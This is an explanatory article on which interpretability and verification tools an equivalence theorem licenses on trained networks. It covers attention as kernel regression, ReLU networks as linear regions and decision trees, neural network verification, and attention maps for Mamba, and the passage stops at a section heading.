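# Which analysis tools an equivalence with a classical method permits on a trained neural network

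## What kinds of equivalence are there, and what could they carry over?

In machine learning, an equivalence result is a theorem that a neural network, or part of one, computes the same thing as an older, well-understood method, such as a piecewise linear function, a kernel method, an associative memory or gradient descent. These theorems interest people who analyse trained models because the older methods come with tools. For example, a statistician who estimates house prices by kernel regression can list the past sales behind any estimate, with the weight of each. If a network is equivalent to kernel regression, an analyst may be able to produce the same list for the network. That inference is sometimes sound and sometimes badly wrong, depending largely on which networks the theorem covers.

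### Networks and attention

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output. θ is a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes its output in layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds another list of weights, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The width of a layer is the number of activations in it.

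Training starts from random weights and changes them by gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. The trained model is the function f with θ set to the weights that training produced.

Most language models are transformers, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and softmax attention is the step that moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position the layer uses three learned matrices to compute three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for a query q is a weighted average of the values:

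output(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one. Positions whose keys have a large inner product with the query contribute most. A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel; Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer, with d = 64. Linear attention is a variant that omits the softmax and needs less computation. Its output is Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·q).

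### Kernel regression and the tangent kernel

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to inputs whose answers are already known. The version closest to attention goes back to Nadaraya and Watson in 1964, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents it as an early precursor of attention. Given training inputs x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ,

prediction(x) = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

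The function K is the kernel, a measure of similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), in which the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Another version of kernel regression, standard in machine learning, predicts Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with coefficients aᵢ that make the formula reproduce the known answers. Both versions add up similarities to the training inputs, but the second also corrects for overlap. If ten training inputs are near-copies, the coefficients divide the weight among them, whereas the Nadaraya-Watson average counts all ten.

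Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found a kernel inside the network itself. Take the gradient ∇f(x; θ) of the output with respect to the weights. It is a vector with one entry per weight, giving the sensitivity of the output on x to that weight. The tangent kernel is the inner product of two such gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

Under the kernel K, two inputs are similar when a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Suppose the output on x′ is too high by e, and the training error is e²/2. A gradient descent step with step size η changes the weights by −η e ∇f(x′; θ), which to first order changes the output on x by −η e K(x, x′). In a finite network, K depends on θ, so it is random before training and changes during training. The empirical tangent kernel is K computed from the actual weights of a finite network, often after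 training.

### Probes and interventions

Two further techniques need no equivalence theorem, and they become important when a theorem supplies only a guess. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) defines both. The first is a probe, a small model, often a linear classifier, trained to read a hypothesised quantity from a network's activations while the network's weights stay frozen. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

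An intervention tests whether the network uses particular activations to produce its output. The analyst runs the network on a clean input and on a copy corrupted in some chosen respect, then reruns the corrupted input with some activations replaced by those from the clean run. Li and colleagues score the result by how far the output moves back towards the clean answer. The score is near 0 if the replacement made no difference and near 1 if it restored the clean answer.

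### Which weights does the theorem cover?

If a theorem connects a network f(x; θ) with a classical method, an analyst studying one trained model mainly needs to know for which values of θ the connection holds.

An exact identity holds for every θ, or for every θ that meets a checkable condition. For example, softmax attention is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel whenever all keys and queries have length one.

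An asymptotic limit does not hold exactly for any finite network, but networks approach it as some quantity grows. For example, as the layer widths of a randomly initialised network go to infinity, its tangent kernel converges to a fixed function that stays the same throughout training.

A construction is an equivalence that holds for at least one setting of the network's parameters θ. For example, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) gives explicit weight matrices that make one layer of linear attention perform one step of gradient descent on a regression problem in its input.

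For queries and keys of length one, the attention identity follows from ‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2 k·q. This makes exp(k·q/√d) equal to exp(−‖k − q‖²/2√d) times a constant, which cancels between numerator and denominator. The bandwidth is then the fourth root of d, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) works out. If the keys have different lengths, each weight keeps an extra factor exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2√d), which favours long keys regardless of their distance from the query, and the layer is no longer a Gaussian smoother. Ordinary transformers don't force keys to have equal lengths, but some large ones do because their designers normalise queries and keys to keep training stable. *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) points out that this normalisation makes softmax attention a proper Nadaraya-Watson estimator. An analyst can also measure the keys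 to check whether their lengths are equal.

Equivalences that connect the same pair of methods can differ in kind, so it would be a mistake to classify them by that pair. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) also connects softmax attention with Gaussian kernel smoothing, but it proves that for any given smoother, some embedding of the data and some pair of matrices make an attention block compute it. This is a construction, so it leaves open what a trained attention block computes.

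Two results linking linear attention to gradient descent are even more alike, and "attention does gradient descent" loosely summarizes both. Wang and colleagues prove an identity about vectors the layer itself produces. For any weights, the output of linear attention equals the result of starting a linear model at zero, taking one gradient step to fit the layer's keys to its values, and applying the updated model to the query. The 2022 construction is an existence proof about a task from outside the network. It concerns a gradient step on the regression problem in a user's prompt, which requires keys and values that copy that problem.

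Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make the same distinction for in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. One hypothesis is that in-context learning equals gradient descent for any weights that ordinary pretraining produces. A weaker hypothesis is that there are some weights for which the two are equal. They argue that support for the weaker hypothesis does not establish the stronger one.

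### Procedure and claim

A tool here is a procedure together with a claim about what its result means. The procedure takes a model and returns a number, a list or a picture. For kernel regression, the procedure might list the training points with the largest weights. The claim is that these are the known cases most like the new one, and that the prediction is based on them.

An equivalence can let an analyst use a classical method's procedure without justifying the usual interpretation of the result. In a layer that meets the unit-length condition, an analyst may read the attention weights wᵢ as kernel weights, with no approximation. But *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that the two methods measure similarity differently. Nadaraya-Watson regression uses the distance between inputs in coordinates fixed beforehand, while attention first multiplies the inputs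 by matrices that were trained to get the answers right. A large weight between two tokens therefore means that it helped to average them together, and they may or may not resemble each other in a way a person would recognise.

Linear attention shows the same gap. The layer can be treated as a memory that stores each value under its key, and the classical linear memory is the one with the smallest squared error over the stored pairs. Suppose the value 1 is stored under the key (1, 0) and the value 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. When queried with the second key, linear attention returns 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 1 = 0.6, although the stored value is 0. The least-squares memory returns 0. Wang and colleagues show that linear attention is the best linear memory only when the keys are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to each other. In a simulated prediction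 task with correlated keys, it had the largest errors of the layers they compared. Linear attention does equal one gradient step, but one step from zero is often far from the best fit, so an analyst who treats the output as a faithful recall of stored content will misread it.

### The rule, and why trained models are the hard case

The quantifiers suggest that an analyst can use the classical method's tools directly when the equivalence is an exact identity, and approximately, with a stated error, when it is an asymptotic limit. A construction would provide only hypotheses, which the analyst would have to test on the model.

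Direct use can establish how a layer behaves without running the model. For example, in an attention layer with unit-length keys and queries and the usual scaling with d = 64, the bandwidth is about 2.8. Two unit-length vectors are never more than 2 apart, so every key lies within one bandwidth of every query. No weight can therefore exceed another by more than about 28%, and the layer averages almost evenly unless its designers rescale the scores. This holds for any trained model of that design.

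*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) gives an explicit error bound for an equivalence that holds in the limit of infinite width. For networks with one hidden layer of width n, after a fixed training time, the squared distance between the network's output and its infinite-width counterpart is at most a constant times (log n)/n. The bound contains a term that grows with the eighth power of training time, though in wide networks this term stays negligible for quite long training. A bigger problem for an analyst is that the distance is between probability distributions over random starting weights. It describes the spread of outputs across many networks trained from scratch, whereas an analyst usually has one deep network that has already finished training.

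Theorems tend to concern networks that are random, infinitely wide or built by hand, because those are the ones mathematicians can analyse. Training instead produces a single θ that depends on the data, the starting point and the optimisation method. Exact identities still apply to a trained network, since they hold for whatever θ training selects. But they also hold for random weights, so an identity alone doesn't show what a model has learned. That information has to come from the numbers the procedure returns on that model.

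Constructions give the weakest evidence about a trained network. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer needs specific parameters to implement an algorithm, and that whether training reaches them is a separate question. Shen and colleagues calculated that the 2022 gradient descent construction, at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, would need key and query matrices with more than 99.99% of their entries at zero. The real matrices are far denser, even if very small entries are counted as zeros. This rules out the published matrices but not versions of them in other coordinates, because a change of coordinates can make a sparse matrix dense without altering what the layer computes.

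Better evidence comes from training models and seeing what they learn. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the performance of small transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard held up much more often than predictions that it is easy. They argue that this is because many "easy" predictions rely on handcrafted constructions that training may not find, while others rely on upper bounds that merely fail to rule the task out. For example, several of the theories classify parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, as easy. The small transformers could not fit even their training data on it, which suggests that the obstacle was optimisation. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still lists relating such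 formal results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

Training can also produce part of a construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies the problem of deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph. A simplified transformer with L layers can solve it if the shortest path between any two connected nodes is at most 3^L steps, which is nine steps for two layers. Under certain symmetry assumptions, the trained weights split into a component that runs the connectivity algorithm and a component that uses each node's number of links as a shortcut. The shortcut works on typical random graphs but fails on adversarial ones, and the mix of training graphs determines which component dominates. Li and colleagues found a similar split in models that track the order of shuffled objects. Training produced either a mechanism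 close to a published construction or a variant that includes a shortcut, depending largely on chance.

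## What can be computed exactly from a network made of linear pieces?

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its graph consists of two straight lines, so a network that combines ReLUs with matrix multiplication and addition is made of linear pieces, whatever its weights. Because this description is exact, the tools for linear functions apply directly to each piece, though there may be a great many pieces.

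### One linear map per region

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + c₁) + c₂. For a given input x, each hidden unit is either on, meaning that its value before the ReLU is positive, or off. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by D has the same effect as applying the ReLU, so

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + c₁) + c₂ = Ax + b, where A = W₂DW₁ and b = W₂Dc₁ + c₂

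D depends on x only through the on/off pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern share the same A and b. Each unit adds one linear inequality that these inputs must satisfy, so they form a convex region with flat sides. In a deeper network, the second layer receives a linear function of x within each first-layer region, so its units also switch along flat boundaries there, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove this for any number of layers in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Within each region, the network is linear in its input with the weights fixed, whereas the linearisation behind the tangent kernel is linear in the weights.

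A network with two inputs and two ReLUs shows all of this on a small scale:

f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| Is x₁ > x₂? | Is x₁ + x₂ > 1? | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| yes | no | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| no | yes | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| no | no | 0 |

At the input (2, 1) both units are on, so the local map is x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and the output is 0. The nearest boundary is the line x₁ = x₂, about 0.71 away, and the map stays exact for any smaller change to the input. At (1, 2), which is across that line, the network outputs −2, while the map from (2, 1) gives −4.

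### Explaining a single output

The entries of A give the effect of each input on the output. At (2, 1) they are 1 and −3, so raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by exactly 0.3. An analyst can also split the output into a contribution of 2 from x₁, −3 from x₂ and a constant 1, which add up to 0.

That split describes the function exactly near (2, 1). It also predicts the effect of removing an input if the removal doesn't cross a boundary of the region. Setting x₁ to zero does cross one, because the input (0, 1) is outside the region, and the output stays at 0 instead of falling by x₁'s contribution of 2, to −2.

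Chu and colleagues used the identity to build OpenBox, a method that finds the on/off pattern for an input, multiplies out the matrices, and reports A along with the inequalities that bound the region. They tested it on two small image classifiers, one for ankle boots and bags and one for coats and pullovers. OpenBox reproduced the networks' predictions on every image, as the identity guarantees. They also tested LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs on perturbed copies of an input. Its predictions differed somewhat from the network's for boots and bags, and much more for coats and pullovers.

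Although exact, the explanations for coats and pullovers were hard to read because the maps of weights over the image were cluttered. Chu and colleagues got clearer maps, which highlighted collars and shoulders, by training a second network with constraints that kept its weights non-negative and mostly zero. Its accuracy was almost the same (86.7%, against 86.8% for the first), but its maps don't help someone who has to explain the first network. The explanations were also only partly stable. About half the images shared a region with their nearest neighbour and so had an identical explanation, while for the rest it could differ.

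These classifiers had only 10 hidden units, but explaining one output remains feasible in much larger networks because A is the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which standard software can compute for any network it can run. Network size becomes a problem when the analyst wants to analyze more than one region.

### How many regions are there?

A network with N ReLUs has 2^N possible on/off patterns, but many are contradictory, so no input can produce them. Chu and colleagues also trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, which has about 4.2 million possible patterns, and found 266 in use. In the two clothing classifiers, they found 78 and 23 out of 1,024. OpenBox collects only the patterns that training examples produce, so it may miss regions that contain no training examples.

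The number of regions depends heavily on the number of inputs. In a plane, n straight lines create at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so a first layer of 64 ReLUs with two inputs has at most 2,081. With 64 or more inputs, every on/off pattern normally occurs for some input, so the same layer has 2^64 regions, about 18 billion billion.

Depth can also multiply the number of regions. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of t doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten copies in a row use 20 ReLUs and have 1,024 pieces, whereas one layer of 20 ReLUs with a single input has at most 21. These weights were chosen by hand, and training may produce far fewer pieces.

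*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) keeps the computation manageable in high dimensions by mapping regions only on a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three training images. The algorithm cuts the slice along the lines where first-layer units switch, computes A and b for each piece, and uses them to find where second-layer units switch inside that piece. It repeats these steps through the last layer. On an untrained one-layer network with 8 million weights and 8,002 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. On VGG-16, a trained image classifier with 138 million weights, it found about 1,000 regions in seven minutes.

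The same computation gives the exact line on the slice where a classifier's output switches from one class to another. Humayun and colleagues sampled images from the boundary between 2 and 3 in a handwritten-digit classifier, and some were plainly 3s, which suggests that the network had put the boundary in the wrong place. An analyst could act on such a finding without interpreting the network's units. But a slice is a tiny part of an input space with thousands of dimensions, and *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves efficient mapping of higher-dimensional slices to future research.

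### The whole network as a decision tree

An analyst who could list every region could rewrite the network as a decision tree. The table above is already such a tree. It tests whether x₁ > x₂, then whether x₁ + x₂ > 1, and then gives the formula for that region. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) gives the general method, with one yes/no test for each ReLU and one linear function at the end of each path. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network. The tests are usually harder to read than those in an ordinary decision tree, because each can involve a weighted sum of all the inputs.

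The tree is informative for very small networks. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree had 16 leaves, and removing those with contradictory conditions left five. The boundaries between the pieces weren't symmetrical around zero, so the network had missed the symmetry of the parabola. The tree also shows that the network continues in a straight line beyond its last boundary on each side, so its error must grow there.

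This conversion to a decision tree doesn't scale. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 filters already gives 2^64 branches, and while pruning may help, most branches will survive if the network has many inputs. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), the node count likewise grows exponentially with the number of neurons and layers. The algorithm in *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does better by creating only the branches that some input can reach. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, its tree grows polynomially with the width. That suits machine controllers, which may have only a few inputs, much better than image classifiers.

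Even compact networks can be expected to produce large trees. Jaakkola and Lee show in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons can represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves because the branches share parameters, and writing out the tree gives up that sharing. Looking at a single path doesn't always help either. VGG-16 has about 3.2 million ReLUs in its first layer, so an exact explanation of why an image falls in its region starts with about 3.2 million inequalities.

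### Proving a property without listing the regions

An analyst often wants to know whether a single property holds for every input in a large set, for example whether every small change to an image leaves its label the same. Given enough time, complete verification either proves that the property holds or produces a counterexample.

Suppose we want to check whether f(x) ≤ 5 in the small example for all x₁ between 1 and 3 and all x₂ between 0 and 2. Bounding the two terms separately gives only f(x) ≤ 6, because the first is at most 2 × 3 = 6 and the second subtracts at least 0. The second ReLU never switches off within this set, but the first can be on or off, so a branch-and-bound verifier splits the problem into these two cases. If the first unit is on, f(x) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, which is at most 4. If it is off, f(x) = 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0. Both maximums are below 5, so f(x) ≤ 5 throughout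 the set.

In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until its bounds settle every case. The search always ends, because the remaining problem is linear once all the units are fixed. A general-purpose solver can do the same search if the problem is written as a mixed-integer program. For a ReLU y = max(z, 0) with z between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, the formulation adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0.

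*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in an annual competition to verify properties of neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry that computes bounds without splitting proved 544 properties, though it ran without a graphics processor.

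The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network. These properties allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. On 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers, which the organisers had picked to include hard cases, the same tool solved only 38. The number of units that can be either on or off within the set of inputs matters more. In one benchmark, the designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more of these units, and the same property becomes harder to verify.

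No tool can be expected to do well on every network. Another benchmark encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles in networks with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT.

Verification software can also give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. The winner gave one, and a tool with a bug in its counterexamples gave 955. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding agent, gave none. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about real numbers while a deployed network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can become valid or invalid depending on how the computer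 evaluates the network. They name proofs that another program can check as a long-term goal. Until tools supply them, an analyst who relies on a "verified" result is trusting the verifier's code as well as the theorem.

### What survives in a language model

Several parts of a transformer break the identity. Softmax attention uses weights that vary smoothly with the input. Normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their size, which also depends on the input. Models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as Swish, z · sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1. Without on/off switches there are no regions to map, and Aytekin's tree for a smooth activation function is infinitely wide.

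Verification still works in part for networks with smooth functions, because a verifier can enclose each function between straight lines and split its range to tighten the fit. However, splitting no longer ends in a linear problem, so the verifier is not guaranteed to reach an answer. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers with only about 70,000 weights each, which the designers had simplified further by replacing the usual normalisation. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so this benchmark is unlikely to reveal whether a tool reports false proofs.

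In the competition's language benchmark, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and the verifier checks only a classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has about 4,000 weights. The two leading tools solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases, but gives no guarantee for a paraphrase that falls outside the box. A counterexample is a point inside the box, and it may not correspond to any sentence.

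Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed linear maps that reproduce a language model's output for a given prompt almost perfectly, in models of up to 70 billion weights. The method works because each operation in these models has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. In attention, for instance, A(x) contains the attention weights. Golden runs the model on a prompt, freezes every A(x) at the value it took, and multiplies everything out to get one matrix per token. The output equals the sum of these matrices times their token vectors, which seems to make complete local attribution possible. The revised version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ for models of up to 14 billion weights.

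Freezing the sigmoid in a Swish unit, which computes z · sigmoid(z), gives a linear map that matches the unit's output at the chosen input but generally not its slope. At z = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76, so the frozen map is 0.88z. The true slope there is 1.09, because the sigmoid also rises with z, so the map mispredicts the effect of even a small change in z. At z = −2 the map gives −1.76, while the true output is −0.24. With a ReLU, the frozen map also has the correct slope, because the switch is exactly 1 or 0 and stays constant until the input reaches a boundary.

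Matching the output at one point is a very weak requirement. For any nonzero input x* and any output y*, infinitely many matrices M satisfy Mx* = y*, and they can give different outputs for every input that isn't a multiple of x*. In the revised paper, Golden calls the maps "pointwise" linear rather than piecewise linear, and says that the analyst must recompute them for every prompt. The ordinary gradient, unlike these maps, correctly predicts the effect of small changes, but multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output of these models.

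The frozen matrices may still contain useful information about how the model handled a prompt. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions dominate each matrix, and many of these translate into relevant words such as "bridge" and "most". Golden also mixed the output of a middle-layer matrix for the phrase "The Golden Gate" into the processing of unrelated prompts. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Because this is an intervention, it provides better evidence than the reconstruction does that the matrix captures something the model can use. But Golden describes the results as a pilot, with one prompt for each of three models.

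Golden suggests that the method's failure on nearby inputs matters less in a language model, because real inputs are sequences of tokens and never fall between them. This is true for tiny changes to a token's vector, but an analyst who wants to know why the model gave an answer will usually ask how a different word would have changed it. Changing a word moves the input much further than a tiny step and also changes the attention weights that the method froze, so the analyst has to run the model again to find out what it does with the new prompt.

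## Can tools made for one sequence architecture be used on another?

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the state, while an attention layer in a language model looks back at every earlier token. To analyze attention, researchers map which earlier tokens each token draws on. For recurrent networks, they ask how much the state can hold and how quickly old content fades. But some attention layers compute exactly the same function as some recurrent layers, whatever the weights, so both sets of tools can be used on any of these layers.

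### Linear attention as a recurrence

At position i, linear attention outputs the sum of vⱼ (kⱼ·qᵢ) over all positions j up to i. The query is the same in every term, so it factors out:

Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ·qᵢ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qᵢ = Wᵢqᵢ

The matrix vⱼkⱼᵀ contains the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. Since Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ, the layer can add each token's matrix to W and then discard the token. The layer is therefore a recurrent network with W as its state. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) derives this recurrence, with a second running sum that normalises the output, and uses it to generate very long sequences up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) identifies the same update, apart from the normalisation, in networks from the early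 1990s in which one network updates the weights of another.

Suppose two tokens have keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) and values 3 and 2, and a later token has query (2, 1). In the attention form, the inner products of the keys with the query are 2 and 3, so the output is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. In the recurrent form, the state is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (1, 1) = (5, 2), and its inner product with the query is also 12.

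Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, treat the two forms as different algorithms for computing the same function. An analyst can therefore compute W for a model run in attention form, or the token-to-token weights for a model run as a recurrence.

A limit on memory is easier to see in the recurrent form than in the attention form. Stored values interfere unless their keys are at right angles, and Schlag and colleagues point out that at most d keys with d entries can all be at right angles to each other. A layer whose keys have 64 entries therefore cannot keep 65 values fully separate, however well it was trained. So they designed a layer that looks up the value stored under a key and corrects it, instead of adding the new value to it.

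The limit doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers. Softmax attention fits the same derivation only if a function first maps each key and query to a longer vector. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that this vector would need infinitely many entries to reproduce softmax exactly.

### The attention matrix inside Mamba

State-space models are recurrent layers with a linear update. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. For one channel of the input, meaning one entry of each token's vector, the layer computes

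hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, yₜ = Cₜ·hₜ

where hₜ is a state with N entries, the matrix Aₜ sets how much of the old state survives, Bₜ sets how the input xₜ enters the state, and Cₜ sets how the layer reads the state out. Substituting each state into the next gives, for the third token,

y₃ = (C₃·B₃) x₃ + (C₃·A₃B₂) x₂ + (C₃·A₃A₂B₁) x₁

In general, yᵢ is the sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over positions j up to i, with Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ·(Aᵢ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁Bⱼ). In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) treat M as an attention matrix, where row i gives the weight of each xⱼ in yᵢ.

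The match is closest in Mamba-2, where Aₜ multiplies the whole state by a single number aₜ between 0 and 1. Then Mᵢⱼ = (aᵢ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁)(Cᵢ·Bⱼ), which is linear attention with Cᵢ as the query, Bⱼ as the key, xⱼ as the value and an extra factor for decay. Suppose the layer in the small example halves its state when it stores the later token. The state becomes 0.5 × (3, 0) + (2, 2) = (3.5, 2), and the query returns 9. The attention form also gives 9, because the earlier token's contribution drops from 6 to 3 and the later token's stays at 6.

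In older state-space models, A, B and C are fixed after training, so M is the same for every input and a map of it shows nothing about a particular text. Mamba computes A, B and C from the input, as a transformer computes its attention weights. But Mamba has no softmax, so the entries of M can be negative and a row need not add up to one.

### Reading decay and state size

An analyst can use the decay factors to calculate how long a layer of this kind retains information about a token. If the factors are around 0.99, a token's weight halves about every 69 tokens. The factors depend on the input, so the analyst has to measure them on real text. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) asked Mamba-2 models for the three most frequent words in a passage and found that the weights on repeated words faded with distance, which may explain why the models miscounted. But a small weight in one channel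 doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, since another channel may decay more slowly, or an earlier layer may have copied the information to a later position.

State size limits what the attention map can look like. Dao and Gu prove that any block of M on or below the diagonal has rank at most N, the state size, so its rows are combinations of at most N patterns. The restriction is severe when N = 1, as in the two versions of the image classifier VMamba that *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) analyses. Here Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ(aᵢ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ is a product of plain numbers, so the ratio of the weights on two earlier positions is the same for every later position. Within a channel, Cᵢ can therefore scale a whole row or flip its sign, but cannot favour one earlier position over another. If a map averaged over channels shows such selective behaviour, it comes from differences between channels.

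### Taking attention maps to Mamba

Ali and colleagues applied three transformer methods to Mamba. Raw attention uses the attention weights unchanged. Attention rollout adds an identity matrix to each layer's attention matrix to account for the connection that skips the layer, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Their attribution method combines the attention weights with gradients for the predicted class.

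The methods need some adaptation because Mamba has a matrix for every channel, while a transformer has one for every head. A very small vision model has 384 channels per layer in its Mamba version and three heads per layer in its transformer version. Ali and colleagues average over the channels, which can hide what individual channels contribute. For example, weights of 0.8 and −0.8 on the same token average to zero even if both channels matter.

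M also covers only one step of a Mamba block. Before that step, a short convolution blends each token with a few neighbours, so column j of M refers to a blend of tokens around position j. A nonlinear function, SiLU (also called Swish), is then applied to the result. After the step, a gate computed from the input multiplies the output, and Mamba-2 then normalises it. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024), the same three researchers include these steps by writing each as a matrix, with the gate, the sigmoid inside the SiLU and the normalisation fixed at their values for the given input. Multiplying these matrices with M gives a single matrix per channel for the whole block, apart from biases and linear maps that mix channels but not tokens.

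Both papers test the methods by masking pixels in ImageNet photographs and measuring how often a small Vision Mamba classifier still labels them correctly. If a method has found the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first. The scores are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better): M alone | Whole block | Least relevant first (higher is better): M alone | Whole block |
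|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

Including the rest of the block improved every score, and by more than switching methods did. The attribution method did worse with M alone than its original version does on a vision transformer (15.4 and 48.1), but better with the whole block. Ali and colleagues warn against concluding from such comparisons that one model is more explainable than another. They also suspect that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would distort the scores.

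Including only some of the steps can make the maps worse. Wolf and colleagues compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in the images. The full matrix classified 79.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, and M alone classified 72.4% correctly. A version that included the gate but left out the convolution got 70.0%. Maps score higher on this test when they cover the object, but a classifier may rely on the background.

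The approach extends to other recurrent designs. Wolf and colleagues derive similar matrices for RWKV and for the recurrent layers of Griffin, which also uses local attention. For RWKV, they ignore a step that mixes neighbouring values. In a hybrid model, an analyst could compute a matrix for every layer, recurrent or not, but Pitorro and Treviso expect hybrids to need adapted methods. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) still reports few thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba.

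### Dividing the output among the tokens

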